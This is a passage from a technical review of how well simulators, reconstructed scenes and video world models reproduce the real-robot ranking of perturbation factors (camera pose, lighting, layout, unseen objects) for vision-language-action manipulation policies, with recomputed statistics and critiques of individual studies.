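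ρ = 1 − (6 × 4)/(4 × 15) = 0.6.

For SIMPLER, the real order without behaviour is layout, language, vision. Only vision and language have changed places, so the squared differences add up to 2 and

ρ = 1 − (6 × 2)/(3 × 8) = 0.5.

No policy can score above 1, so an average of 1.000 means that unseen objects were the most harmful category for all five policies, both on the robot and in REALM. Agreement for each policy is more convincing than a match between two averages, but the policies may share weaknesses because three belong to the π family and two are versions of GR00T. Layout was the most harmful category for every policy in VLA-Arena, while no single category was the most harmful for all of them in SIMPLER.

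REALM's largest error is overstating the harm from reworded instructions. On the real robot, rewording did about a third as much harm as a new layout (0.241 against 0.679, both measured from the mildest category), but in REALM it did nearly three quarters as much (0.473 against 0.644). A team that relied on REALM would have ranked the four problems correctly but spent too much effort on varied instructions.

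### What the scaling leaves out

A score of 0 for vision means vision was the mildest of the four categories, not that it was harmless. The paper reports neither the success rates behind the scores nor those in the unchanged scene, so readers can't calculate how much each category lowered success.

The team probably has those baseline results. With four perturbation categories each in VLA-Arena and REALM and three in SIMPLER, there would be (9 × 4 + 9 × 4 + 7 × 3) × 5 × 20 = 9,300 simulated rollouts. Adding an unperturbed condition to each simulator gives exactly the reported 11,800. Adding one to the robot trials gives 1,125 rollouts, ten more than the paper reports. Publishing the baselines would let others check whether the order holds for both absolute and relative drops.

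The scaling also affects the paper's correlations for sensitivity. For REALM, the Pearson correlation is 0.875 and the Spearman correlation is 0.924 across 20 pairs of real and simulated values (five policies, four categories). Behaviour and vision make up half of these pairs and match almost perfectly because of the scaling, so layout and language, the two categories in the middle, have little influence. The Pearson correlation between the average profiles of REALM and the robot is 0.96. It would still be 0.82 if REALM's values for layout and language were swapped, which would put those two categories in the wrong order.

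REALM's mean absolute error over all 20 values is 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1, but pairs that match automatically lower this average. Nearly all of the error comes from layout and language, where it averages about 0.22.

### Do good policy rankings go with good factor rankings?

The paper also compares the order of the five policies under each category. These are the Spearman correlations with the real order:

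| Simulator | Vision | Layout | Language | Behaviour | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REALM | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.700 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.575 |
| SIMPLER | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | | 0.400 |

The simulators rank in the same order here as for sensitivity (1.0, 0.6 and 0.5), and the team reports a clear positive association between the two kinds of agreement. If this association held in general, correlations between policy rankings could serve as evidence for both, and they are much more common than correlations between factor rankings.

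Three simulators are too few to establish that simulators that rank policies better also rank factors better, since two unrelated orders of three items match one time in six. The match also depends on SIMPLER's missing category. On the three categories that every simulator covers, VLA-Arena and SIMPLER have the same order (layout, vision, language), so both have a factor correlation of 0.5. VLA-Arena's average policy correlation on those categories is 0.60 and SIMPLER's is 0.40, so VLA-Arena is better at ranking policies but no better at ranking factors. The association remains only because REALM does best at both.

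A simulator can rank the policies correctly within a category and still misjudge how much that category hurts them. VLA-Arena puts all five policies in the right order under new wording, yet it wrongly makes new wording the mildest of the four categories. REALM, by contrast, reproduces the average order of the categories but misses some of the differences in how they affect particular policies. It ranks π0.5 first, GR00T N1.7 second and GR00T N1.6 last under every category, whereas on the robot N1.7 was first under vision and fourth under language.

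Some of the policy correlations also depend on very small differences between policies on the real robot. Under layout changes, REALM's only ranking error is swapping π0 and GR00T N1.7. If the real gap between those two is g, the MMRV across five policies is 2g/5. The published value is 0.008, so g is about 2 percentage points, or roughly one real rollout in 45. VLA-Arena makes the same error and also swaps π0-FAST and GR00T N1.6, which doubles its MMRV to 0.016. The second gap is therefore also about 2 points, and one different outcome on the robot could have erased REALM's lead in correlation (0.9 to 0.8).

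Under visual perturbations, SIMPLER has a higher Spearman correlation than REALM (0.7 against 0.6), but its ranking errors are more serious, with an MMRV of 0.102 against REALM's 0.046. SIMPLER ranks GR00T N1.6 above both π0.5 and π0, so three policies have violations. An MMRV of 0.102 means that these violations add up to 0.51, so the largest must be at least 0.17. A team that used SIMPLER to choose N1.6 over π0.5 would have lost at least 17 percentage points of success on the real robot.

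The team cautions against treating the results as a definitive ranking of simulators or policies, because the tests covered only one type of robot and a limited set of tabletop tasks.

### What the categories contain

In this study, "vision" covers only blur, contrast and lighting, which were at the bottom of REALM's own ranking. It leaves out new distractors and a moved camera, the visual changes that usually do the most damage. The real trials support the claim that blur and lighting are mild, but they don't test camera pose, which did the most harm to RT-1 on Google's robot. The paper gives blur and lighting a single score, so it can't show which matters more.

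At the other end, unseen objects and the position of the handled object ranked first and second in REALM. The real trials support both placements, which is useful because the ranking mostly lacked hardware evidence. But these categories come from the top and bottom of the ranking, where the differences are largest. A harder test would compare categories ranked next to each other, such as distractors and a change in the object's size.

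Before making the comparison, the team changed REALM's layout perturbation. According to the appendix, it left the handled object in place and changed only the objects around it, so the team moved the handled object instead. Sedlacek and colleagues list the handled object's position as a separate factor, though, so the team may have been describing the distractor test. Moving the object is the better test of layout, but the team doesn't state in the appendix whether it decided on this before seeing the real results. If it decided afterwards, REALM's accurate score for layout would be weaker evidence.

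Matching was hardest for unseen objects. The simulators have different collections of objects, so the team used each simulator's default test. VLA-Arena has two levels of unfamiliar object, and the difference between them is enormous. These are success rates that Zhang and colleagues list for policies trained only on the easiest level:

| Policy | Familiar objects | New examples of a known kind | Entirely new kinds |
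|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 80% | 52% | 4% |
| OpenVLA | 80% | 60% | 0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| UniVLA | 34% | 76% | 16% |

π0 loses 28 points with an unfamiliar mug and 76 with an unfamiliar kind of object. The June 2026 paper doesn't specify which level of unfamiliarity it used. If it used the milder one, or mixed the two, that could explain why behaviour perturbations did so much less harm than layout perturbations in VLA-Arena. Less familiar objects might have made behaviour the most harmful category. The simulator's ranking would then have had a correlation of 0.8 with the real robot's, with no change to the simulator's graphics or physics.

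The level also affects which policy looks best. π0 ties for first with familiar objects, but UniVLA is clearly ahead with new objects of a known kind. The 2026 conference version of *VLA-Arena* cites such reversals as a reason to test at every level. They are also a reason to match the severity of each change between the simulator and the robot before judging the simulator.

### Different tasks, cameras and training data

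SIMPLER's low scores may be a poor guide to how well it works on the robots it was made for. Li and colleagues designed it around Google's robot and the WidowX, a smaller arm, but the real trials used a DROID arm. Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also point out in *PolaRiS* that SIMPLER's method of pasting objects over a photograph doesn't work with a moving wrist camera, which most current VLAs rely on. The June 2026 paper doesn't explain how it gave the policies a wrist view in SIMPLER.

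Training data is another difference between the simulators. Where the team had to build a new task in a simulator, it recorded demonstrations there and fine-tuned all five policies on them. Each policy got the same data, so comparisons between policies are fair, but comparisons between simulators may not be. The paper calls its first set of REALM results "zero-shot", meaning without fine-tuning in the simulator, and it doesn't list which tasks in the other two simulators needed new data. The policies may therefore have been fine-tuned in VLA-Arena but not for those REALM results.

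Such practice alone could change the order of the factors. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned six VLAs on VLA-Arena's easiest tasks and found that most still performed well when the instructions were reworded. They attribute this to the policies repeating memorised movements and making little use of the instruction. Rewording does little harm to a policy that barely uses its instruction, which may be why language perturbations hurt least in VLA-Arena but not on the robot.

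The team ran one experiment to check whether mismatched tasks could explain the differences between simulators. The worst match was the task of putting a banana into a box, because the simulators used different objects for it. In REALM, the team replaced the banana with corn, a courgette, a hot dog, a carrot and a cucumber in turn. For each object, it collected a few demonstrations and briefly fine-tuned the policies. Success rates changed, but the five policies ranked in the same order every time. The team concludes that a simulator's fidelity matters more than small mismatches between objects.

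For policy rankings on this one task, the experiment makes object mismatch a less likely explanation, but it does not do the same for factor rankings. The team swapped objects only in the default scene, so there was no order of perturbations to compare, and sensitivity depends on success rates, which changed with the swap. Fine-tuning on each object also removed the unfamiliarity that made unseen objects so harmful in the main experiment. The experiment did not vary fidelity, since every object appeared in the same simulator.

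### Fine-tuning in the simulator

The team recorded demonstrations of each task in REALM with a virtual-reality controller and fine-tuned the policies on these demonstrations to make REALM's rendered images more familiar to them. It then repeated the simulated tests and compared the new results with the same real-world results.

| Measure of agreement with the robot | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
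| Policy ranking: Spearman | 0.700 | 0.875 |
| Policy ranking: Pearson | 0.785 | 0.878 |
| Policy ranking: MMRV | 0.030 | 0.015 |
| Sensitivity: Spearman | 0.924 | 0.955 |
| Sensitivity: Pearson | 0.875 | 0.970 |
| Sensitivity: mean absolute error | 0.110 | 0.041 |

Every measure improved. The average order of the four categories was already correct, so sensitivity improved mainly because the relative sizes of the effects became more accurate. The gain didn't come from making the policies better at everything, since the π policies, for example, sometimes succeeded less often at stacking a cube after fine-tuning than before.

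The team compared 5, 10 and 20 demonstrations per task and found that more data did not always help. Five improved several measures, and ten gave the best agreement on both policies and factors. With 20, the policy ranking was still reasonable, but agreement on sensitivity fell below that of REALM without fine-tuning. The team attributes this drop to the policies overfitting to a simple simulated task and no longer reacting to changes such as new wording, much as Zhang and colleagues suspected in VLA-Arena.

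This result is also the paper's best evidence that agreement on policy ranking and agreement on the factor profile should be treated separately. With the same simulator, tasks and real trials, additional fine-tuning damaged the factor profile but left the policy ranking usable, so a team that checked only the ranking would have missed the damage.

*PolaRiS* independently supports light fine-tuning, though only for ranking policies. Jain and colleagues tested VLAs for the DROID arm in simulated copies of six real scenes. Without simulated training data, the correlation between simulated and real results was too low to rank the policies accurately. They then continued training the policies on a mixture of 90% real and 10% simulated data. A few hundred steps improved the correlation considerably, 1,000 steps made it consistently strong, and training for too long weakened it again.

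Jain and colleagues took their roughly 350 simulated demonstrations from 15 other scenes, which had none of the objects or tasks used in the tests. Adding these worked about as well as adding demonstrations of the tested tasks. Adding demonstrations of different tasks in the test scenes worked slightly better, possibly because demonstrations of the tested tasks lead to quick overfitting. Using other scenes and tasks also seems safer for perturbation tests, because the policy can adapt to rendered images without memorising the movements the test requires. Neither paper tests this for factor rankings.

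In REALM, the demonstrations varied object positions so that policies would not memorise a single path. This makes sense for training, but it gives the policies practice with one of the four categories being compared. After fine-tuning, the harm from a new layout therefore depends partly on how widely the demonstrators moved the objects. Demonstrations with varied lighting or wording could shift the results for those categories in the same way.

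Fine-tuning also means that the simulated and real results come from different weights. The change was larger for GR00T. Its usual DROID version describes movements by the gripper's position and orientation, but the team's recordings used joint angles, so the two GR00T policies also had to learn a new format. An appendix mentions "real-world co-training" without describing it, so it's not entirely clear what training the policies had before they ran on the robot.

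The size of the improvement is uncertain too. The results after fine-tuning probably use ten demonstrations, which the team chose as the best of three amounts by comparing each with the real trials. Using the same trials to choose the amount and to report the agreement tends to overstate the agreement. The remaining error of 0.041 is also very small for 45 real rollouts per policy and category. If a policy's best and worst categories are 50 percentage points apart on the robot, one rollout with a different outcome can change a sensitivity score by 0.044.

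New real trials, with different tasks or policies, would show whether ten demonstrations is a good general choice. Until then, a team that fine-tunes policies for simulated perturbation tests needs some real results to tell whether it has fine-tuned too little or too much.

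## Scenes reconstructed or generated from images of the real workspace

In most of the studies so far, researchers built the simulated scene by hand or chose one similar to the real scene, so a perturbation could do different amounts of harm in simulation and on the real robot simply because the scenes differed. Two newer approaches start from images of the real workspace. In the first, software rebuilds the scene in 3D from photographs or video, and a physics engine simulates how the robot and the objects move. In the second, a video model generates the images the robot's cameras would record as it moves, without a physics engine.

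Reconstructed and generated scenes both give the policy realistic images, but most teams that use them have checked only whether policies or tasks rank in the same order in simulation as on the real robot. A team at Google DeepMind changed the scene in both settings and compared how the changes ranked by how much they hurt the policy. One other team published enough numbers for readers to make that comparison themselves.

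### A scene scanned from video

PolaRiS, built by Jain and colleagues, needs a two- to five-minute video of the workspace. Software represents the scene as many small coloured discs, called Gaussian splats, and adjusts them until images rendered from them match the video. A second scan produces splats that move with the robot's joints. The software also extracts a solid surface from the scene's splats, so that simulated objects can rest on the table and collide with it. A generative model turns photographs of each object into a 3D model, and a person then arranges the scene in a graphical tool. A new scene takes less than 20 minutes of human work and usually less than an hour overall.

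Moving an object or a camera in such a scene only requires new coordinates. A printed calibration board in the video sets the reconstruction's true scale, so a shift of 10 cm in the simulator corresponds to 10 cm on the real table. Lighting is harder to change because the splats store the colours that the camera recorded, including the effects of the room's light and shadows. Simulating a dark room therefore requires either a second scan or an edit to the colours.

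Jain and colleagues compared policies on the real robot and in simulation in six scenes, all unperturbed. In each scene, they ran each policy 20 times on the robot and 50 times in simulation. The Pearson correlation between the policies' simulated and real scores averaged 0.9 and was 0.81 in the worst scene. This is strong evidence that simulated and real robots rank policies similarly, but it doesn't show whether they agree on which perturbations hurt a policy most.

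A smaller experiment in the same paper tested π0-FAST on three tasks, replacing either the real images or the real dynamics with simulated ones. Simulated dynamics with real images caused no loss of performance, but simulated images with real dynamics lowered it by about 25%. So even in a carefully scanned scene, the images are the main source of error, and most perturbation factors act through the images. A policy already impaired by slightly wrong shadows in simulation may react more strongly to a new tablecloth there than it would on the real robot.

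### Six perturbations on one side only

*RoboSnap* describes a system that reconstructs a scene from a single photograph. It turns each object on the table into a solid 3D model, then adjusts the objects' positions until none float or overlap. A generative model produces the rest of the room as splats, including the parts the photograph doesn't show. Experimenters can then move an object by an exact distance, but a camera moved far from its original position will show a partly invented room.

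*RoboSnap* tested six perturbations on a real arm, with 300 rollouts per condition (30 on each of ten tasks). It compared π0.5 policies trained only on real demonstrations with policies trained on both real and simulated ones. The table shows success rates in percent and drops in percentage points.

| Change on the real robot | Real data only: success | Drop | With simulated data: success | Drop |
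|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | | 41.7 | |
| Added objects | 29.0 | 3.7 | 39.0 | 2.7 |
| Room light off | 26.3 | 6.4 | 37.3 | 4.4 |
| Tablecloth | 25.7 | 7.0 | 35.0 | 6.7 |
| Object moved about 10 cm | 16.7 | 16.0 | 33.0 | 8.7 |
| Camera moved | 13.3 | 19.4 | 31.7 | 10.0 |
| Different starting position of the arm | 5.7 | 27.0 | 23.3 | 18.4 |

The order is the same for both sets of policies, although for those trained only on real data the light and the tablecloth are just two rollouts apart. (The paper describes the average drops of 13% and 8% as relative, but they are absolute. The relative drops are about 41% and 20%.)

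This would be an excellent reference for a simulated ranking, but the team never produced one. It simulated the same six kinds of change, but only to generate training data. Its comparison of simulation with reality covers the ten tasks without perturbation, and gives a Pearson correlation of 0.887 for π0.5 and 0.849 for π0. Each correlation compares tasks within one kind of policy, so it shows that simulation and reality agree on which tasks are difficult. Testing whether they also agree on the order of the factors would take another 1,800 simulated rollouts, at the same 30 per task, and no new robot experiments.

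Adding simulated data to the training set roughly halved the harm from a moved camera or object but hardly changed the harm from a tablecloth. The simulated camera and object shifts may therefore have resembled the real ones more closely than the simulated table textures resembled the real tablecloth. However, the added data also included ordinary simulated demonstrations, so the improvement may have come partly from those.

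### Scene changes written by a language model

*WorldComposer* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) starts from a 360-degree panorama. A language model selects what to change and writes a one- to three-sentence instruction that alters the room's layout, style, texture or lighting, or several of these, while leaving the tabletop where it is. A generative 3D model then produces the new room. To test unfamiliar objects, the system picks others of the same kind from a library, with different shapes, materials and physical properties.

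Two automatic filters check each new room. One makes sure the table is still flat enough to work on. The other compares images of the old and new rooms from eight viewpoints, using a network that summarises each image as a list of numbers. If the average cosine similarity between these lists is above 0.90, the system discards the room and tries a new instruction. This sets a minimum for how much an "unseen scene" differs visually from the old room, but no maximum, and it doesn't control which properties change.

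Lu and colleagues tested four policies on three tasks at four levels: the training conditions, an unseen scene, an unseen object, and both together. They trained two versions of each policy, one on 100 simulated demonstrations per task and the other on 50 real ones. At each level, they ran 100 simulated and 20 real rollouts per task. They report a Pearson correlation of 0.91 between simulated and real results and conclude that simulation preserves both policy rankings and "generalization trends".

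The 0.91 covers 16 points, one for each combination of policy and level, so it mixes differences between policies with differences between conditions. The published success rates make it possible to separate them. These are the absolute drops in points, averaged over the three tasks:

| Policy | Unseen scene: simulated | Unseen scene: real | Unseen object: simulated | Unseen object: real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
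| ACT | 28.0 | 41.7 | 38.3 | 33.3 |
| Diffusion Policy | 7.0 | 26.7 | 31.3 | 33.3 |
| SmolVLA | 5.7 | 8.3 | 30.0 | 25.0 |
| π0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 28.3 | 16.7 |
| Average | 11.7 | 20.4 | 32.0 | 27.1 |

The four policies rank in the same order in simulation and on the robot at every level, apart from one tie in simulation. For three policies, the same change, either unseen objects or unseen scenes, hurts more in both settings. The exception is ACT, which lost more from unseen objects in simulation and more from unseen scenes on the robot. The correlation between simulated and real drops is 0.69 across the eight pairs, well below the published 0.91 for success rates.

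ACT's reversal could be due to chance, because its two real success rates differ by only 5 rollouts in 60. The sizes of the drops show a clearer pattern. A new scene lowered success by about the same small amount in simulation and on the robot for the two VLAs, SmolVLA and π0. For the two policies without vision-language pretraining, the drop was much larger on the robot than in simulation, by 14 points for ACT and 20 for Diffusion Policy. The physical scenes may have differed more from the training scene than the generated ones did, which would have hurt only the less robust policies. Lu and colleagues don't pair each physical scene with a generated one, so their results can't rule this out. The twins' different demonstrations are another possible cause.

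They also tested a Diffusion Policy on the real robot after training it on 50 simulated demonstrations. It succeeded in 33% of rollouts in unseen scenes and 25% with unseen objects. A Diffusion Policy trained on 50 real demonstrations succeeded in 33% and 27%. Unseen objects were slightly harder for both, which suggests that the source of the demonstrations mattered little for this policy. But each figure comes from 60 rollouts, too few to be confident about the gaps of 6 to 8 points between unseen scenes and unseen objects.

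### A severity scale with no physical counterpart

In *RobotArena ∞*, Jangir, Zhang and colleagues (2025) build scenes automatically from existing robot recordings. Their software estimates the camera's position, turns the objects into 3D models, and places them in front of a cleaned background image. They then change the scenes in three ways, by replacing the background image, swapping the positions of objects, and shifting the colours.

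The colour shift has the most exact severity scale of any perturbation in these reconstructed scenes. It rearranges the red, green and blue channels of the image, for example by swapping red and blue, at strengths from 0 to 100% in steps of about 33%. Changing the lamps or paint in a real room can't reproduce this effect, but a team could apply the same calculation to the real camera's images before the policy receives them. They could do the same with blur and contrast, so for all three factors the simulated and real perturbations could match perfectly, as they can for changes in wording.

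Jangir and colleagues compared simulation with a real robot on one task, putting a carrot on a plate, using three policies and no perturbations on the robot. RoboVLM and SpatialVLA succeeded in both settings, while Octo failed in both. Someone who knew that exactly one policy would fail would have had a one-in-three chance of guessing which. The team considers a broader check very difficult because it would require reproducing the textures and camera positions of scenes that other laboratories recorded. Existing recordings make it easy to create many simulated scenes, but researchers often have no access to the real workspace where they could test the results.

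### Predicting the robot's camera images

Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, replace the simulator with Veo 2, Google DeepMind's video model. They fine-tuned it on robot recordings to generate the images that would follow from the current camera images and a planned sequence of robot poses. The policy chooses its next movements from the first images, the video model generates the result for all four cameras, and the policy responds to the new images. After eight seconds, a person watches the video and marks the rollout as a success or a failure.

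To add a perturbation, the team:

1. takes an image from the overhead camera in an ordinary scene;
2. describes the change in words to an image-editing model, which redraws the image;
3. uses another version of Veo 2 to generate matching views for the other three cameras;
4. changes the instruction if the task involves a new object, and starts the rollout from the edited images.

The researchers then recreated the edited scenes on the real table as closely as they could. This reverses the usual procedure, in which the simulated scene is built to match the real one.

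The robot was an ALOHA 2, which has two arms, and it performed five tasks. The study includes more than 1,600 real rollouts. Eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy took part in the unperturbed tests, which covered 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and five of them also faced these four changes:

- Background: a red, green or blue cloth on the table.
- Small distractor: a soft toy 3 to 4 inches in size (about 8 to 10 cm).
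- Large distractor: a soft toy 10 to 12 inches in size (about 25 to 30 cm).
- New object: an unfamiliar object to handle, such as a teacup or a toy jeep, with a new instruction.

The team's "background" is closer to the table texture that Xie and colleagues tested with patterned paper than to the wall they changed.

### The predicted order and the real one

For the policy that did best without perturbation, the video model predicted that distractors of either size would do the least harm, the cloth more, and the new object the most. Choromanski and colleagues report that the robot results confirmed this, with a Pearson correlation of 0.86 and an MMRV of 0.06 between predicted and real success rates.

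The predicted ranking can't match the real one perfectly, because the MMRV is above zero. If no two predictions tied, any pair in the wrong order differs on the robot by at most 4/2 × 0.06 = 0.12, or about 12 points. The misordered pair may be the two distractors, which the team describes together as the least harmful, but the pair can't be identified from either statistic.

A mistake of that size could also be noise on the robot. If the unperturbed tests used each of the 80 combinations once per policy, they account for 640 of the real rollouts. The other 960 or so, spread over five policies and four changes, would give about 48 per condition. Near a success rate of 50%, the difference between two such conditions has a standard error of

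√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 48) = 0.10,

or 10 points. Four conditions are also very few for a correlation, and unrelated results would reach 0.86 or more about one time in 14.

The result is still valuable because the team ran the same policy in simulation and on the real robot, deliberately matched the changes, and compared their effects with one another. The best-supported prediction is that a new object does the most harm. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* reports the same worst category for five other policies on a different robot. In many of the failures in the generated videos, the policy reached for a familiar object instead of the one in the instruction, such as a banana when told to pick up a pink brush, which may explain why new objects do the most harm.

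Across the five policies, predicted and real success rates agreed well under the cloth and the distractors. Agreement was harder to judge with new objects, because every policy did badly and the differences between policies were small. The change that hurts policies most can therefore be easy to identify but a poor test for choosing between them.

### When the video itself fails

Predicted success rates were lower than real ones, both with and without perturbations. The size of this gap probably varies between perturbations, which could affect their predicted ranking. Choromanski and colleagues found that the video model simulates contact poorly, especially with small objects, and in one video a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else. Such errors probably matter more when the robot has to grasp an unfamiliar teacup than when a teddy bear sits nearby.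 They may therefore account for some of the predicted harm from new objects, and so for part of the agreement between the predicted and real rankings.

Other video models have done worse. Jain and colleagues tested Ctrl-World, an open model, on their own scenes. Its videos often contained hallucinations during contact, and its ranking of policies had an MMRV of 0.22.

Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RoboWorld*, generated 4,186 video rollouts of eight policies. They started the rollouts from the first images of real tests in RoboArena, a benchmark in which several laboratories evaluate policies on DROID arms. To try to separate the policy's failures from the video model's, they had a vision-language model score each video from 0 to 5, with partial credit if the policy had made progress before the video broke down. The policies' scores closely matched the real leaderboard (Pearson 0.989,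 Spearman 0.970). With a success-or-failure score, the Spearman correlation fell to 0.922.

Partial credit helps to rank policies because they are all tested with the same video model in the same scenes. It doesn't fully solve the problem for perturbations. If the video breaks at the moment of contact, the rollout gets a 3, even if the policy would have finished the task and earned a 5. If a new background makes the video break more often, good policies will lose points and the background will look harmful.

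Jeon and colleagues also edited the starting images to show eight extreme settings, including a spacecraft, a mine tunnel and an underwater station. They removed bad edits by hand, which left 746 images. Policy scores in these settings correlated at 0.970 with the ordinary RoboArena leaderboard. They take this as a sign that the method could test policies before anyone deploys them in such places.

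But no policy was tested in a real spacecraft or mine, so the 0.970 compares generated rollouts in extreme settings with real ones in ordinary rooms. It shows that the edits barely changed the order of the policies. A video model in which the new background had no effect could produce the same number. The result therefore doesn't show how much each of the eight settings hurts the policies, or which hurts them most.

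### Realistic images and exact changes

An ordinary physics simulator stores a number for almost everything in the scene, including a lamp's brightness and a cup's mass. Reconstructed scenes keep some of these numbers, while generated video has very few.

| Change | Reconstructed scene | Generated video |
|---|---|---|
| Object moved 10 cm | Exact, through new coordinates | Approximate, through an edited image |
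| Camera moved 10 cm | Exact position, but areas missing from the scan may look wrong | The model has to invent the new view |
| Room light dimmed by half | New scan or edited colours | Approximate, through an edited image |
| Large toy added | Exact size and position, with a 3D model | Approximate size and position |
| Object twice as heavy | Exact, through the physics engine | No direct setting |

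Choromanski and colleagues chose changes that suit their method, because a red cloth or a toy is either present or absent, and a photograph is enough to check that the generated scene matches the real one. None of their four changes moves the camera, dims the light or shifts the object by a measured distance. Their results therefore can't show whether a video model would predict that a 10 cm camera shift does more harm than a 5 cm one, and a factor's rank often depends on the size of the change.

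Image editing can also predict harm without generating video. *Predictive Red Teaming* (2025) presents a method that edits a robot's normal camera images to show a change, then measures how often the policy's internal representation of the edited images looks abnormal. A higher rate means a larger predicted drop in success. In more than 500 trials, the method predicted the relative and absolute effects of different factors. Some edits looked unrealistic, and the method can't test a change that the cameras don't show, such as a heavier object.

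For visible changes, a team could skip the editing step. For example, it could put a real tablecloth on the real table, record one set of camera images, and have the video model generate all the rollouts from them. The images would show the real perturbation, but the team would have to set up each condition once. Choromanski and colleagues already have physical copies of their edited scenes. They could start the video model from real images of those copies and compare the predictions with the published ones, which would show how much of the error comes from the edited images and how much from the generated video.

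## Where simulation and hardware agree, factor by factor, and why they differ

Seven paired studies rank at least some of the common factors by how harmful they are. In the table, 1 marks the most harmful of the listed factors that a study tested. The simulation rank comes before the slash and the real-robot rank after it. A dash means the study gives no rank.

| Factor | Xie and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Pumacay and colleagues | Sedlacek and colleagues | *A Practical Recipe*, with REALM | Choromanski and colleagues | Lu and colleagues |
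|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera pose | 1–2 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 3 / – | 4 / – | – | – | – |
| Table texture | 1–2 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 2 / – | – | – | 2 / 2 | – |
| Background | 3 / 5 | 3–4 / 3–4 | 6 / – | – | – | – | 2 / 2 |
| Lighting | 4–5 / 4 | 5 / 5 | 4 / – | 5 / – | 3 / 3 | – | – |
| Distractors | 4–5 / 3 | 3–4 / 3–4 | 5 / – | 3 / – | – | 3 / 3 | – |
| Object colour | – | – | 1 / – | – | – | – | – |
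| Object pose | – | – | – | 2 / – | 2 / 2 | – | – |
| New objects | – | – | – | 1 / – | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |

Some entries need caveats. Sedlacek and colleagues ranked factors by RMSD, which counts gains as well as losses. *A Practical Recipe* combined lighting with blur and contrast, and Lu and colleagues changed the whole room at once. The real-robot rankings for Choromanski and colleagues come from the team's description, which leaves out at least one misordered pair. Colosseum V2 is missing because its average correlation doesn't show how each factor ranked.

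The rankings for Li and colleagues use the average drop across their two RT-1 policies. It is unclear which real drops belong to which policy, but swapping the two columns doesn't change the average. On the robot, the average drop is 41.7 points for the camera, 27.8 for table texture, 9.7 each for background and distractors, and 6.3 for lighting. SIMPLER produces the same order under all three ways of counting gains, except that background and distractors no longer tie. The Spearman correlation is 0.97 each time, which is better evidence for SIMPLER than the results for either policy alone.

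New objects have the most consistent rank, coming first in both simulation and hardware in three studies. Camera pose and table texture also take the top two places in both settings for Xie and colleagues and for Li and colleagues, but both comparisons use the same real-robot results, so they are evidence from only one robot. Lighting ranks low in every complete pair of simulated and real results. Background changes rank the most, from third in Factor World to fifth on Google's robot.

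The moves between studies are larger than the moves between simulation and hardware within a study. In the hardware tests for *RoboSnap*, added objects did the least harm of six changes. They did the most harm of four in Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, which covers more than 10,000 trials on a real two-armed robot. The policy was OpenVLA-OFT, trained only in simulation. These are the results for the version with the most varied training data, averaged over five tasks from the published counts:

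| Change on the real robot | Success | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | |
| Lighting | 44.8% | 5.2 |
| Another object of the same kind | 40.0% | 10.0 |
| Tablecloth | 38.3% | 11.7 |
| Two to eight distractors | 24.0% | 26.0 |

Both studies used real robots, so simulation can't explain why distractors are at opposite ends of their rankings. We can therefore learn little about simulators by comparing one laboratory's simulated ranking with another's real one. Jin and colleagues also ran simulated tests with unfamiliar versions of these factors, but report one simulated average per policy and task. Splitting that average by factor would make their study one of the largest paired comparisons.

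### One name, several sizes of change

Where the factor is the same in name, the size of the change can still decide its place. *RoboLab* varied simulated scenes for three policies trained on real DROID recordings. The tasks were simple ones: putting a banana, or a banana and a cube, into a bowl. The success rates, in percent, were:

| Change | π0.5 | π0-FAST | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light: colour | 96.7 | 93.3 | 6.7 |
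| Light: shadows | 100 | 90 | 0 |
| Light: dim | 90 | 70 | 70 |
| Light: overexposed | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Background | 85 | 70 | 25 |
| Table texture | 87.5 | 60 | 22.5 |
| Object moved, 10 cm range | 95 | 55 | 22.5 |
| Object moved, 20 cm range | 95 | 40 | 20 |
| Object moved, 30 cm range | 62.5 | 35 | 17.5 |
| External camera moved | 85 | 45 | 50 |
| Wrist camera moved | 60 | 25 | 10 |

Varying object pose hurt π0.5 less than a new background did when the range was 10 or 20 cm, but at 30 cm it hurt almost as much as displacing the wrist camera. Two teams testing the same policy in the same simulator could therefore reach opposite conclusions about object pose if one stopped at 20 cm and the other went to 30 cm. For π0-FAST, moving the object also hurt less than moving the external camera when the range was 10 cm, but more when it was 20 cm.

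The paired studies often don't match perturbation sizes between simulation and hardware. Pumacay and colleagues shifted each simulated camera by up to 0.1 along each axis and rotated it by up to 0.05 about each axis. If the units are metres and radians, that is 10 cm and about 3 degrees. They don't report how far they moved the real camera to its two new positions, so if camera position ranks differently in simulation and on hardware, the cause could be the simulator or a larger move in one of the two.

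The size of the change is harder to quantify for new objects. Jin and colleagues replaced a cup with another cup or a bell with another bell, which lowered performance by 10 points, a smaller drop than a tablecloth caused. Choromanski and colleagues asked the robot for an unfamiliar kind of object and changed the instruction to match. New objects rank first in the cross-study table, but that ranking probably applies to unfamiliar kinds of object and shouldn't be extended to a different brand of cup.

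### A darker room without darker images

The same physical change can affect the policy's camera images differently in simulation and on hardware. Many real cameras adjust their exposure when a room gets darker, so the policy may receive nearly the same image as before. In simulation, dimming a lamp darkens the image unless the simulator also imitates this adjustment.

*Camera equalisation of an 11.5× drop in environmental illuminance* (Cowling, 2026) tested the effect of dimmer light on an SO-101, a low-cost arm with a front camera and a wrist camera. The four policies tested, ACT, Diffusion Policy, SmolVLA and π0.5, were all trained on the same 50 demonstrations of putting a green ball into a basket. Each policy had ten rollouts at about 520 lux and ten at about 45 lux. Together, they succeeded in 20 of 40 rollouts in normal light and 19 of 40 in low light. The 95% interval for the change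 in success rate runs from a loss of 23 percentage points to a gain of 19, so a moderate loss remains possible.

The recordings explain why so little changed. Pixel values rise more slowly than the light itself, roughly as its 1/2.2 power. The light reaching the front camera fell by a factor of 10.7, so with fixed exposure its average brightness of 161 (on a scale from 0 to 255) should have fallen to about

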